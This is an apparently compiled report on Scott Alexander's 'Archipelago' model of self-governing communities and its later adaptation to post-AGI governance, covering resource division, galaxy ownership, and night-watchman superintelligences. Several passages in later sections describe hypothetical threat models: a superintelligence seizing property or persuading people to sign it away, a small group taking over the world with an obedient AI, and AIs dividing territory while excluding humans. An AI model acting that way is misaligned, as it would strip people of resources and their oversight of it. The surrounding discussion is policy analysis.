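# Scott Alexander's Archipelago as a model for governance after AGI

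## What Alexander proposed in 2014

Archipelago is a model of political order that the American blogger Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 7 June 2014. In it, many small communities govern themselves by very different rules, people join and leave them freely, and a thin central government keeps the peace between them. Writers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, its counterpart for the effective altruism movement, have since used the model, or ones built like it, to think about how people might share resources and power once machines surpass them. (LessWrong's users also say "archipelago" when they mean letting different groups keep different norms of discussion, which is a separate matter.)

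The later writing often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Alexander's essay, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), starts from a difficulty in liberalism, and its argument involves neither AGI nor superintelligence.

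### The problem with harm

Alexander defines liberalism as the rule that people may live as they please so long as they harm no one else. The rule's scope depends on what counts as harm. His Strict Principle of Harm allows the government to act only against violence and theft. His Loose Principle of Harm also allows it to act against indirect damage, such as harm done through advertising, films or the habits of neighbors.

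Alexander argues that the strict reading overlooks too much. A tobacco billboard doesn't injure or rob anyone, but if more people take up smoking where such billboards stand, it is hard to reply that the smokers simply made their choice. He also gives an example from his own life. While he was on a diet, his coworkers kept leaving open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge, and he knew he would take at least one. He thought that being free to refuse the donuts didn't solve the problem, though he did not think that anyone had wronged him or that the hospital should ban them.

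Opposing political camps can use the same reasoning. Suppose someone on the left would restrict films that degrade women, given proof that the films lead to more rape. That person has accepted the principle that would let a conservative restrict whatever weakens close-knit religious communities, if there were proof that such communities make people more trusting and less violent. Alexander thinks there is a good deal of evidence for the conservative claim, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He wants a political philosophy that can deal with such proof if it turns up.

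The loose reading restarts the conflict that liberalism was meant to end. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that people without a government would all fight one another, and that they would all be better off under a ruler strong enough to crush any troublemaker. Alexander accepts this and adds that factions then fight over control of the government. Catholics who no longer kill Protestants, for example, can still outlaw Protestantism. He describes liberalism as a further truce in which each side gives up outlawing the other. The truce holds only while all sides accept a neutral rule, and a ban on indirect harm is not neutral, because anybody can find some indirect harm in what they oppose. One person wants to ban gay marriage because it will supposedly spread disease. Another wants to ban private schools because a few of them may teach children to hate gay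 people. The two sides can argue about the facts forever, and in the meantime the stronger side gets its way. Religious freedom worked because it let people live together without settling which religion was true.

### The wizard, the ships and the charters

Alexander presents his proposal as a fairy tale. A wizard has a map of an archipelago that geographers have missed, and he has no wish to rule it. He offers directions and a free galleon to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives start communities that ban sexual deviancy and show only wholesome films. Social justice activists start communities where nobody uses slurs. Objectivists, followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, live under the Strict Principle of Harm with no regulation of business. Some people who badly want to lose weight start a community with no donuts in the doctors' lounge.

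Most communities write a charter that sets out their founding ideals and form of government, which can be anything from a direct democracy to an absolute monarchy. They invite only people who share those ideals. This is supposed to remove the dilemma about harm, because people still police culture, sometimes harshly, but only among others who have chosen to live that way.

The wizard then unites the communities under a government called UniGov, whose duties make up most of the design. UniGov bans war, and every community contributes to a common military. It also deals with externalities, the harms that one community's activity imposes on others. Alexander says the military's only job is to stop communities from invading each other, but he also has it force communities to cut their carbon emissions if these threaten the rest and they refuse to stop.

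UniGov also prevents memetic contamination, the spread of ideas or media into a community that has chosen to keep them out. If a community wants no media that objectifies women, nobody may broadcast such media to it. If another wants to live without modern technology, nobody may bring in televisions. This applies the Loose Principle of Harm at a community's borders. A community can keep a film out simply by objecting to it, without proving that the film does damage.

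### The daughter who wants to leave

Alexander calls protecting children UniGov's most important task and gives an example. A group of conservative Christians, tired of a godless world, founds a community he names Christiantopia, where they pray together and are happy. Then one couple has a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian and who, unlike her parents, never chose the community's charter.

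Alexander says the least UniGov can do is guarantee free movement. When the daughter decides to leave, she walks to a nearby UniGov embassy and asks for a free ticket, and the next day she is on another island among lesbian separatists. If anyone in Christiantopia blocks her way to the embassy, threatens her family or otherwise pressures her to stay, UniGov burns the city and salts the fields. The punishment is comically severe, but it has a purpose. An exit right, meaning a member's enforceable right to leave a community and join or found another, does little to protect members if the community can make leaving dangerous.

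Free tickets don't help a child who has never heard of the embassy, or who believes that she is evil or that leaving would betray her parents. Alexander admits he has no elegant solution, but he offers a practical one: strict laws on child-rearing, plus a class that every child must take from a UniGov representative, whatever else the community teaches. The children learn what other communities exist, get a basic picture of the world free of indoctrination, and find out where to ask to leave. The list of communities starts with the capital, which UniGov runs as an inoffensive default for people with no preference. It ends with a reminder that anyone who gathers enough supporters can have a galleon and settle new land.

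The class is a large exception to the rule on memetic contamination. Christiantopia may refuse all films and televisions, but it must admit a teacher who will tell its children about the world their parents left. Without this exception, only people who already knew about the right to leave could use it. The capital has to admit everyone, because ordinary communities may restrict immigration and a person whom none of them wanted would otherwise have nowhere to go. The daughter who takes the free flight still leaves behind her parents, her friends and the place she grew up in, and no UniGov rule addresses that loss.

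UniGov's last problem is people who benefit from a community's spending and leave before contributing their share. For example, parents might move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, have their children educated, then return to a low-tax community before they have paid for anyone else's. Alexander proposes charging such people higher taxes in their new home and sending the money to the old one. He notes that the daughter might then have to pay Christiantopia, which oppressed her, so he suggests giving the extra tax to UniGov instead, which would still discourage the practice. But she might still have to pay the tax. To exempt her, UniGov would have to distinguish people who fled from people who took advantage, and Alexander doesn't say how.

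Alexander also doesn't say who staffs UniGov or how anyone could remove them. He imagines that people love it, and that Christians and capitalists alike gladly pay its taxes and take pride in belonging to the Archipelago of Civilized Communities, because it alone lets them stay different from one another.

### Nozick, Patchwork and a role-playing game

Alexander acknowledged that the American philosopher Robert Nozick had proposed something similar. Most of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends the night-watchman state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. The last part tries to show that such a state can also be inspiring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick describes a framework that enforces peace among voluntary communities, leaves them free to recruit members, and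 protects each person's liberty to enter and exit. The idea is often called meta-utopia, a term also used in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), and it means a setting in which people pursue many different utopias instead of a single one.

Nozick thinks people differ so much that he finds it incredible that one society could be best for everyone, and even more incredible that anyone already knows enough to describe it. He asks his readers to imagine cavemen trying to design the best possible society for all time, and then to explain why their own attempt would be any less laughable. Nobody knows which communities would suit which kinds of people either, so he concludes that the sensible course is to search. Communities form, compete for members, copy one another and fail, and people find out what suits them by trying different ones.

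Nozick's framework is weakest in its treatment of people who would force their own kind of community on others. He calls them "imperialistic" utopians, and distinguishes them from "missionary" utopians, who hope to persuade everybody, and "existential" ones, who want their own community and leave others to theirs. The framework has to restrain the imperialists, but Nozick wanted this argument to stand without the moral claims about rights that he makes earlier in the book, and it is not obvious what else could justify restraining them. One reply is that imperialists have no good grounds for the certainty they act on. That may give them a reason to reconsider, but it is a weak justification for using force against those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an open fight among communities might even be more informative, since it would show which of them could defend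 themselves. In Alexander's version, the wizard forbids communities to attack each other.

Alexander described UniGov as a perfect night-watchman state apart from its rules on children and the way it evens out taxes. This understates its role, because UniGov also polices carbon and the flow of media, and it runs a city. It levies taxes, whereas Nozick's minimal state sells protection to clients. Nozick also allowed that his framework might have no central authority at all. In a later passage on racial separatism, Alexander adds reparations for communities that start with less, and redistributive taxes from wealthier communities to poorer ones. He doesn't work out rates or rules, and he doesn't discuss unequal starting points anywhere else in the essay.

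These additions fit Alexander's own view of the model as a liberal and even leftist utopia more than a libertarian one, though he thought conservatives could like its cohesive small towns. It extends liberal tolerance of differences between people to whole communities, and it lets oppressed people threaten to leave. If workers can move at public expense to a communally owned factory nearby, the owner of their current factory may have to let them unionize.

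A more recent relative is Patchwork, which Moldbug (2008), in *Patchwork*, described as a world of many small sovereign states, each run like a corporation, whose residents have no vote but can move away. (Mencius Moldbug is the pseudonym of the American writer Curtis Yarvin.)

The model also seems to have begun as a game. Since his school days Alexander had helped to run Micras, an invented planet whose players each built and governed a country. In *Things I Learned By Spending Five Thousand Years In An Alternate Universe* (2013), he recalled that most players developed a country in their own image before joining federations. The account of what happened next comes from a different version of Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), which somebody pasted beside the familiar text on an anonymous comparison page. Both versions carry his name and the same date. The page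 doesn't establish where the unfamiliar version came from, and that version contains at least one error, placing Moldbug's Patchwork proposal ten years before 2014 when it dates from 2008. Two details lend the unfamiliar version slight support. A copy of the familiar essay is tagged "conworlding", the hobby of inventing worlds, although nothing in its text explains the tag. A fellow player also commented under the 2013 post that Alexander had once built a world to compete with Micras.

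According to this version, Micras was faltering by 2011 because its players wanted incompatible things. Some had knights on horseback, others had steel quotas or mile-long starships, and nobody could explain why the starships hadn't conquered the knights. Alexander started a parallel game in which a transhuman goddess wiped out civilization and her human viceroy gathered the survivors under a world government called Archipelago. Any tribe with a coherent philosophy could apply for a homeland and name the level of technology and magic it thought best for human flourishing. The government then used its transhuman powers to seal the homeland in a field that held it at exactly that level, and kept every other group out.

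About two dozen people played, and new statelets appeared almost weekly, among them a monastic order, a tribe of cannibals and a copy of Plato's Republic in a giant cave. Alexander gave himself absolute power over the game. It faded after about a year, partly because important players left and partly, he admitted, because he tried to shape the backstory more than some of them liked. One hobby project says little about politics. But if the account is genuine, the communities stayed separate from the start only because a power far beyond human strength held the borders, and the wizard of the familiar essay is what remains of it. (Later writers would give that job to an AI.)

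### Why Alexander thought it impractical

Alexander offered the model as "a sort of pure case we can compare ourselves to" rather than recommending it as a plan. Some readers have defended it on those terms. One, commenting on the LessWrong post *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, said the essay was meant to help people judge whether a decision moves toward the model or away from it.

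One obstacle is that the real world has no empty land comparable to the wizard's islands. Some people form communes, and a few hope to build settlements at sea, but Alexander did not expect the United States to become Archipelago any time soon.

The other obstacle is that people rarely use the exit rights they already have. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* quotes Alexander's earlier piece against the neoreactionaries, a movement around Moldbug that treated exit as a cure for bad government. Americans can buy a cheap passport and move to any country that will accept them. Canada is next door, equally rich and mostly English-speaking, and it has policies that many Americans say they prefer, yet almost none of them move there. The fifty states have real differences in taxes, schools and gun laws, and moving between them takes only a car and a rented room, but few people move for political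 reasons. Property, family, friends and jobs keep them where they are. Alexander says the people who can leave a country behind are refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich.

Alexander had made this observation before the 2014 essay, where he wrote that he guessed he still felt that way. He gave no migration figures to support it, and it has more than one possible explanation. People may stay put because moving is hard, or because the differences between Canada and Ohio are too small to justify a move. Archipelago would offer much larger differences, but Nozick had noticed something similar even where the alternative was radical. In a 1978 essay, he estimated that about six percent of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a socialist commune that was open to them and, he thought, reasonably attractive.

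If few people would leave, the problem extends beyond the daughter in Christiantopia. The factory owner makes concessions only because his workers might leave. Rulers who know that their subjects are unlikely to leave have much less reason to treat them well, however good the embassy's service is.

Alexander thought societies could become more like Archipelago in small steps. His example was a conservative Christian law school in Canada that a province was trying to deny accreditation. He disliked the school's views but thought it should exist, since students who disagreed could go elsewhere. He had more hope for subcultures, especially online ones, where people already choose their company and their group's rules without having to move. He himself, for example, was closer to various Finns and Australians than to his next-door neighbors.

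Alexander mentions the singularity, the imagined point at which machine intelligence rather than people drives progress, only once in the essay, while speculating about virtual reality. He expects the world after it to include something like virtual reality, but warns that the comparison may be hopelessly crude, and then returns to social networks and Bitcoin. He does not discuss what such machines might do for UniGov.

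Alexander's model relies on empty land, easy movement and a wizard who acts as enforcer. He acknowledged that the first two are missing in the real world. The wizard is missing too, though he did not list that as an obstacle. Later writers have asked, in various ways, whether advanced AI could supply these things. Alexander did not group the three himself, but this report does so to put the later proposals in order.

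## Who applies the model to a world after AGI, and how resources would be divided

Explicit uses of Alexander's essay in writing about the world after AGI are brief and hard to find. In the clearest one, *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines people choosing among several self-contained societies and refers readers in a footnote to a post on the "Archipelago" idea. Someone discussing descriptions of good futures on the EA Forum also mentioned an "archipelago" utopia in passing. Other writers propose similar arrangements without mentioning Alexander, and they say more about how resources would be divided.

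### Karnofsky's four doors

Karnofsky wanted to explain why descriptions of utopia put readers off. He thinks they sound dull because they lack conflict, totalitarian because everyone in them lives the same way, and alien because they differ so much from the life readers know. So he describes several utopias, ranging from a slightly improved present to something unrecognizable, and then a world that contains them all.

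Everyone in that world starts in a waiting room with four doors. Door 1 leads to today's world without problems such as disease, hunger, racism, sexism and nonconsensual violence. Door 2 leads to constant pleasure or, in another version, constant serenity. Door 3 leads to a world where nobody lacks anything material. People there spend their time on art, games and science far more ambitious than today's, though they still compete, envy each other and fail. Door 4 leads to a similar world whose residents have become much calmer through practices such as meditation. Anyone can design another world and add a door to it, and that world may have its own waiting room.

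Each person also chooses how to reconsider. One option is to remember the waiting room at all times and return by silently reciting a pass code. Another is to forget it, live behind the door for ten years, and then find oneself back there, free to resume the old life or try a different one. People who remember can't reliably convince those who have chosen to forget. Karnofsky gives everyone a lifespan long enough for about two tries of sixty or seventy years behind each door, and perhaps much longer.

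Karnofsky's scenario keeps the free choice among communities in Alexander's model but drops most of its government. It relies heavily on digital minds, which run on computers and are either copied from humans or newly made. Worlds that ran as separate simulations wouldn't pollute each other's air or broadcast into each other's homes, so UniGov would have much less to do. But somebody would still have to run the computers. Karnofsky assumes as much wealth and technology as his worlds require, and he doesn't say how much computing power each world would get or who would decide. He expects real societies to improve through many small decisions, and doesn't intend the scenario as a blueprint.

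### Liberal pluralism and its neighbors

*A path to human autonomy*, an essay on LessWrong, shares some of Alexander's concerns but little of his design. It recommends tight worldwide control of dangerous AI and biotechnology while some people become digital minds to keep up with AI. Unenhanced humans, enhanced humans and AIs would live alongside one another, nobody would have to accept enhancement, and everyone would have to tolerate moral differences. The essay doesn't sort them into separate communities, and its text doesn't mention Archipelago.

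*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 EA Forum survey, describes a closer match, though it doesn't mention Archipelago either. It sorts hopeful visions into five overlapping groups. The one closest to Alexander's model is liberal pluralism, the view that no person, group or AI may impose its values on others, so different ways of life must be able to coexist. This applies even to a superintelligence that is confident it has worked out the right values. Exit rights are supposed to enforce the rule, since people can't be trapped in a utopia they are able to leave.

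Liberal pluralists in this sense would accept it if everyone freely came to live the same way, because they don't value variety for its own sake. They would object if competitive pressure had left people with no real alternative.

The survey favors liberal pluralism for two reasons. First, people have no reliable way to check whether anyone, human or machine, has found the correct values, and many moral beliefs that people once held with confidence now look monstrous. Second, spreading the wrong values across the universe may be impossible to undo, which makes it a worse mistake than losing time by waiting. These are good reasons to keep several ways of life going for now, but weaker reasons to keep them going forever, because they would lose their force if people ever found a reliable way to identify the correct values. To justify a permanent commitment, liberal pluralists need their other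 premise, that domination is wrong even when the dominator is right.

That premise separates them from supporters of viatopia, the philosopher William MacAskill's name for a society that serves as a way station. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* provisionally lists its features. A viatopia would keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public deliberation so that better arguments win out over time. It would also be hard to overturn. Many kinds of community might flourish there, partly to help people find out where to go next. Their members might eventually decide to converge, whereas under liberal pluralism their coexistence can be permanent.

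The survey contrasts both with a "cosmic bargain", a one-time settlement in which humanity accepts a limited part of the universe and its AI successors take the rest. Such a bargain fixes the boundaries permanently, whereas liberal pluralists want people to keep moving between communities. The two are partly compatible, since humans could run their own portion on pluralist lines, but they would still have to divide it among themselves.

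### What a leaver would take along

Alexander could be vague about property because his wizard had free islands. A person who left a group took none of its land, but this did little harm because anyone with enough supporters could ask for another island. After AGI, the equivalent of land would be matter and energy in space, or computing power for digital minds. The supply would be enormous, but people could still claim all of it.

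Suppose 100 people live on 100 units of resources, and a new community needs 5 units to support itself.

| Who owns the resources | What one leaver takes | Leavers needed to found a community |
|---|---|---|
| Each person owns an equal share | 1 unit | 5 |
| One person owns 90 units and the rest share 10 | About 0.1 unit | 50 |
| Existing communities own everything | Nothing | No number is enough |

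All 100 people have the same formal right to leave in each case. With equal shares, five unhappy friends can leave and found their own community. When one person owns 90 units, half the population would have to agree on a way of life before they had enough resources to try it, while the rich person could found eighteen communities alone or fund other people's on terms of their choosing. When communities own everything, someone who leaves can only ask to join another existing community, which would have to support a new member without gaining any resources.

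A common reserve would help. If the 100 people set aside 20 units for newcomers, four new communities could start even though their founders brought nothing. The reserve would serve the same purpose as the wizard's free land, but it would run out.

### Equal claims that people can sell

An equal start can turn into the second case through ordinary trade. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues. It describes a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, and is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Alexander, who did some of the writing, explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the team had moved its discussion of galaxy auctions into an epilogue and a supplement because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

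In the epilogue, people across the world receive claims to resources in space and may trade them for assets on Earth. Those who were already wealthy buy up other people's galaxies, so wealth from before AGI becomes permanent ownership of much of the universe. Everyone else is rich by the standards of 2026 but never catches up. The supplement discusses making people wait before they sell and releasing resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium.

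One LessWrong user roughly estimated what galaxies would sell for at auction. Humanity could reach matter equivalent to about 20 billion Milky Ways. If these were worth as much in total as everything people own today, each would cost about $25,000. A person with the world's average wealth of around $60,000 could buy two and a half, and a billionaire could buy 40,000. Prices might also turn out much lower, in which case whoever held power a thousand years later might declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales.

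Critics on LessWrong objected to the epilogue within the month. They argued that a second mansion adds little to anyone's life, while extra galaxies could greatly extend it. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, and lifespan might grow almost in proportion. Someone with a single galaxy would then live for an extremely long time but still die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. The critics also pointed to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw a few people take control within a decade. If people expect AGI to freeze the distribution of wealth, they also have a reason to take reckless risks now and to fight any safety measure that delays their gains. The supplement acknowledges a version of this last danger.

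One remedy would be to bar people from selling their share, pledging it against a loan or leasing it out for a thousand years, much as many countries forbid people to sell their organs. This would protect the leaver's one unit in the example above. But founding a community means pooling resources, and if five people have turned their five units into houses and machines, a member who leaves can't take a fifth of them. The law would have to permit pooling and set rules for how a community repays members who leave.

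Under the milder rule of Karnofsky's third door, people trade fairly freely but can't fall below a minimum level of resources. If the minimum is half a unit, one buyer in the example could acquire at most 49.5 units from the other 99 people, and ten people who left could still start a community.

The critics' other remedy leaves most of space unclaimed. People would divide the region within 1,000 light-years now, then assign each further shell through some later contest or civic process. This comes closest to Alexander's frontier, because it reserves land for people who don't exist yet. It also gives people an incentive to multiply. If one of the 100 people made 100 copies before the next equal division, that person's group would make up 101 of 200 claimants and get just over half of what was divided. A rule that treated all the copies as one claimant would prevent this. But copies may come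 to disagree, and a copy with a hundredth of a unit would have too little to go anywhere.

### Alexander on inequality after the singularity

Alexander has worried less about permanent inequality. Around January 2025 he responded to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, which argued that wealth would stop changing hands once AI did all the work. According to the essay, nobody could move up by working or founding a business, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and their ranking would never change.

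His reply, Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...*, lists reasons this might not happen. Voters who tolerate billionaires today might be less patient with immortal, unemployed ones, and governments could tax large fortunes until they leveled out, which he thought fairly likely. He also noted that the world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, which leaves a lot of room.

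One of Alexander's scenarios is Archipelago in all but name. Each plutocrat becomes the immortal god-king of a colony world. These worlds compete for subjects with each other and with colonies that no plutocrat runs, probably by offering better material conditions. People who like none of them can stay on Earth or pool their resources and do something else. If people had no resources to pool, the competition would be much weaker, because the god-kings would only have to make better offers than one another. The scenario therefore depends on subjects keeping some income when they move, which Alexander provides for elsewhere in the piece with a universal basic income.

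That income could itself create inequality. Alexander supposes that everyone receives $50,000 a year and that investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who saves half would begin the second year with $25 million, while a neighbor who saved nothing would have only another $50,000. After a thousand years, people alive at the start would be like gods compared with the young. He takes this to suggest that the interesting inequality may be between generations rather than between today's rich and poor. The young would include everyone born into a community without choosing it, like the daughter in Christiantopia. This is a problem for Archipelago because these people have the best reason to found a new community but would have the fewest resources to do it.

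In January 2026, Alexander mocked the fear of capture by oligarchs in an Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He described such capture as a narrow range of outcomes between total annihilation and limitless plenty, and wrote that people would be fine even then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander reasoned that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He was partly joking, and a moon would be ample for most communities, but its owner would have received it as charity. In 2014 he had proposed that poorer communities receive taxes and reparations, which don't depend on a rich person's generosity.

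### Near resources and distant galaxies

The proposals so far treat resources as largely interchangeable. Stratified Utopia, which *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* summarizes, instead divides them by location, because people want different things from the universe. People with "mundane" values care about family, parties and sacred sites. They want resources close to home, and beyond a certain amount, more makes little difference to them. People with "exotic" values, such as utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible, care a great deal about quantity and much less about location. So the inner shells around Earth could preserve recognizably human life, and the outer ones could serve more exotic aims. Each side might get about 99 percent of what it wants. Markets, bargaining or even an autocrat with mixed preferences could produce this division.

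People want different enough things to make a trade plausible. If humanity were offered ten billion years of superb life on Earth, on condition that nobody ever used anything outside the solar system, many people would accept at once, while a committed utilitarian might consider accepting the worst mistake in history. Both could be satisfied if the first group kept the solar system and the utilitarians took the galaxies.

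In the example of the 100 people, this might leave 95 of them with 5 units near home and the other 5 with 95 distant ones. That is extremely unequal, but at the time of the division nobody has given up anything they cared about. It becomes a problem when people change their minds, because someone who grows up in an inner shell and comes to want a galaxy may find that every galaxy already has an owner. For this reason, according to the survey, the scheme's success depends on people's values staying different from one another.

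Distance also does not help when two groups want the same place near home, such as a holy site, because no number of remote stars would make up for losing it. The usual suggestion is a lottery, though its supporters rarely explain who would run it or make the losers accept the result. Another problem is that a person or AI with unlimited wants might trade peacefully while unclaimed matter remained, but would eventually want the matter that other people were living on.

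### Would anyone really own a galaxy?

All these schemes assume that a claim to a galaxy would still hold after superintelligence arrived. In January 2026, skeptics on LessWrong argued that it wouldn't. They said property rights depend on the power of owners or states to defend them, and a superintelligence would be stronger than either. It could take what people owned, as the Spanish used better weapons to take the Aztecs' gold. Even an AI that obeyed the letter of the law could easily persuade people to sign everything away, they argued, and one that really cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it took over.

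Defenders of the property scenario conceded that it was only one of several possibilities. They noted that companies train today's AIs to follow a written specification, which includes obeying the law. If that method kept working, the people in charge during the transition would be wealthy, would have little time to redesign society, and would see no reason to abolish money. Others argued from game theory that rivals who respect whoever arrived first often do better than rivals who always fight, and that wolf packs keep to strict territories for something like this reason. Skeptics replied that AIs might well respect each other's territory without including humans in the arrangement.

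Another reply described how ownership could start over. A small group gains control of an obedient superintelligence, takes over the world, and then disagrees about what to do with it. Its members agree to divide the universe into slices that spread outward from Earth. Each member can do as they like in their own slice, subject to a few common rules, such as a ban on simulations built for torture. A new generation of AIs enforces the boundaries. The reply's writer considered this scenario unlikely but not absurd.

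The result resembles Archipelago in having separate domains, a few shared rules and an enforcer nobody can defeat, but only the conspirators own land. This suggests that the skeptics' argument is strongest against shares that follow old wealth, since a new ruler could ignore old stock certificates. Equal shares wouldn't depend on the old property system surviving, but whoever controlled the superintelligence would have to create new rights for billions of people with no power to demand them, and then keep defending those rights.

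## Who would keep the peace between communities

Even if people divide resources fairly, a community can attack its neighbor or stop its own members from leaving. Alexander's UniGov could prevent both because it was stronger than any single community. If Christiantopia could have defeated UniGov, it could have stopped the daughter from using her free ticket to leave.

UniGov's army came from the communities, however. If enough of them had acted together, they could have withheld their soldiers and taxes. This made UniGov easier to overthrow, but it also kept it from turning on everyone at once. A superintelligence with its own factories and weapons wouldn't need the communities' help. It could protect the smallest community against all the others combined, but the communities couldn't stop it if it went wrong, even by acting together. People who propose such an enforcer therefore try to give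 it a narrow job.

### A night watchman for the whole world

The LessWrong post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies Nozick's term for a minimal state to relations between countries. Its author, who works on AI alignment, assumes that researchers have learned to build AIs they can trust, but that the United States and China are racing toward artificial superintelligence (ASI) and might go to war over it. Under the proposal, the leading powers would get through this period by building a superintelligence to keep the peace. The post doesn't mention Alexander, but one commenter described the world of Tim Underwood's novel *The Accord*, which has a similar permanent enforcer, as "Archipelago-like."

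The night watchman would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary murders to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia invaded anyway, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. It would have to watch the world closely enough to notice such threats, which the author thinks is easy for armies and somewhat harder for viruses. It would also either prevent anyone from training a rival superintelligence or inspect the training to make sure the new system wouldn't interfere. Since it would keep improving itself, it could allow other AIs to become more capable over time.

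Some of its other duties go well beyond a night watchman's. It would block early claims to large parts of space, keep AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and stop extortion in negotiations. Critics in the comments replied that most bargaining uses some kind of leverage, and that no major power would give it up. Another commenter asked what would replace war as the last resort when talks fail. Without war, everyone on Earth could simply keep what they have, but nobody owns space yet. The powers might have to settle who gets it before signing, although the author wanted to leave that for later.

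The author prefers to create the peacekeeper through a treaty between the United States and China. The two countries would agree on a written list of its duties, then build it openly enough for each to check that the training followed the list and that nobody had hidden a backdoor. The author compares this to the US Constitution, whose drafters compromised over the slave trade because almost any union seemed better than none. Enslaved people had no say in that compromise, which makes the comparison less reassuring. The author would likewise reluctantly accept an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan if China wouldn't sign without it, so the peacekeeper might from the start leave one of the communities that most needed it unprotected.

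A panel of people could settle unclear cases, or the night watchman could simulate such a panel. The major powers would have to reach a consensus to change the night watchman's duties or retire it. The treaty wouldn't name those powers, because the United States and China might not matter in a hundred years. If the two countries couldn't trust a single system, each might build its own, with the Chinese one overseeing America and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else.

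People would still decide almost everything else. They could form a world government, write its constitution, and choose whether to surround the sun with energy collectors and how to use the power. The author expects them to have AI advisers much smarter than anyone alive today, and sees no need to answer these questions in advance.

Unlike UniGov, this arrangement doesn't give anyone a right to leave their country, which is an important gap. The night watchman would protect countries from each other, as UniGov's army does, but it wouldn't open embassies like UniGov's. A government that quietly stopped its citizens from emigrating would violate none of the listed duties, unless its rule amounted to a permanent dictatorship.

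### An enforcer on every probe

Enforcement becomes much harder once people settle other stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026) uses the term "galactic anarchy" for a future in which settlers set up whatever societies they like with no common authority. This is roughly Archipelago without UniGov, though the main text doesn't cite Alexander. Forethought took its solution from a passing remark in the space supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that Alexander helped write.

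UniGov's threat to burn a city only deters people who expect its army to arrive. Punishment after the fact doesn't work between galaxies. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, the neighboring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and each might then prefer to strengthen its own defenses and leave the fighting to others.

Defense may be easier than attack in space, in which case most star systems would have little to fear from invasion. But one rogue system could still do great harm. It might burn up whole stars to send its probes ahead of everyone else's, or create suffering on a far larger scale than factory farming. It might also trigger vacuum decay, a speculative event in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle it reaches. Nobody could flee, because the bubble would arrive as soon as anyone could see it. Forethought hopes that physics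 doesn't allow this.

The number of colonies makes even very small risks serious. Suppose each star system has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever going rogue. A billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would contain a thousand trillion systems, and about a million of them would go rogue.

Forethought would therefore put the enforcer in place before anything goes wrong. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a nightwatchman, a superintelligence that would remain more powerful than anything else in the colony the probe founded. It would monitor heavy industry, inspect new superintelligences, and audit how people used their computers. It would enforce a short universal code: respect property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman on board.

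The nightwatchman could also make trade possible. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, spends resources on something Andy values, and in return Andy runs digital copies of Earl in the Andromeda galaxy. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check on Andy and make him comply. It might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as scientific research or defense against aliens.

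The surveillance would be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility in every inhabited system. Forethought accepts that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy, and wouldn't trust any present government with such power. It would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Forethought expects engineers will eventually be able to prove that an AI stays within its assigned role.

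Forethought also calls the plan a lock-in event. A code that covered too much or was too hard to change could block moral progress. Rogue actors could find gaps in a minimal code, or rewrite one that was too easy to change. Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen updates, for example after a vote. But an update can't travel faster than light, so a vote on Earth wouldn't change the rules in Andromeda for over two million years.

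Identical nightwatchmen might all share one fatal bug. Using different designs would avoid this, but each new design adds another chance that one fails and lets its colony go rogue. Large numbers make faulty nightwatchmen likely, just as they make rogue colonies likely. If one nightwatchman in a trillion failed independently, a thousand trillion of them would include about a thousand failures. Forethought therefore asks for perfect reliability, which it admits nobody can achieve today.

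The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others, and most of the people who ever live might be born after that point. They would be free of the surveillance but would have no protection against a local tyrant who wanted to create suffering.

### A separate utopia for each person

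People who live apart may need less policing. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) takes this idea to its limit, giving every person a separate utopia. Each person's AI advocate would work out what they would want on reflection and build a world to match, and people could pool resources to share one. Baseline rules would forbid everyone from torturing an unwilling victim or using their utopia as a weapon, and advocates could create new minds only if those minds would enthusiastically agree to exist. Roko quoted Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* in the comments, whereas the two night-watchman texts do not cite Alexander directly.

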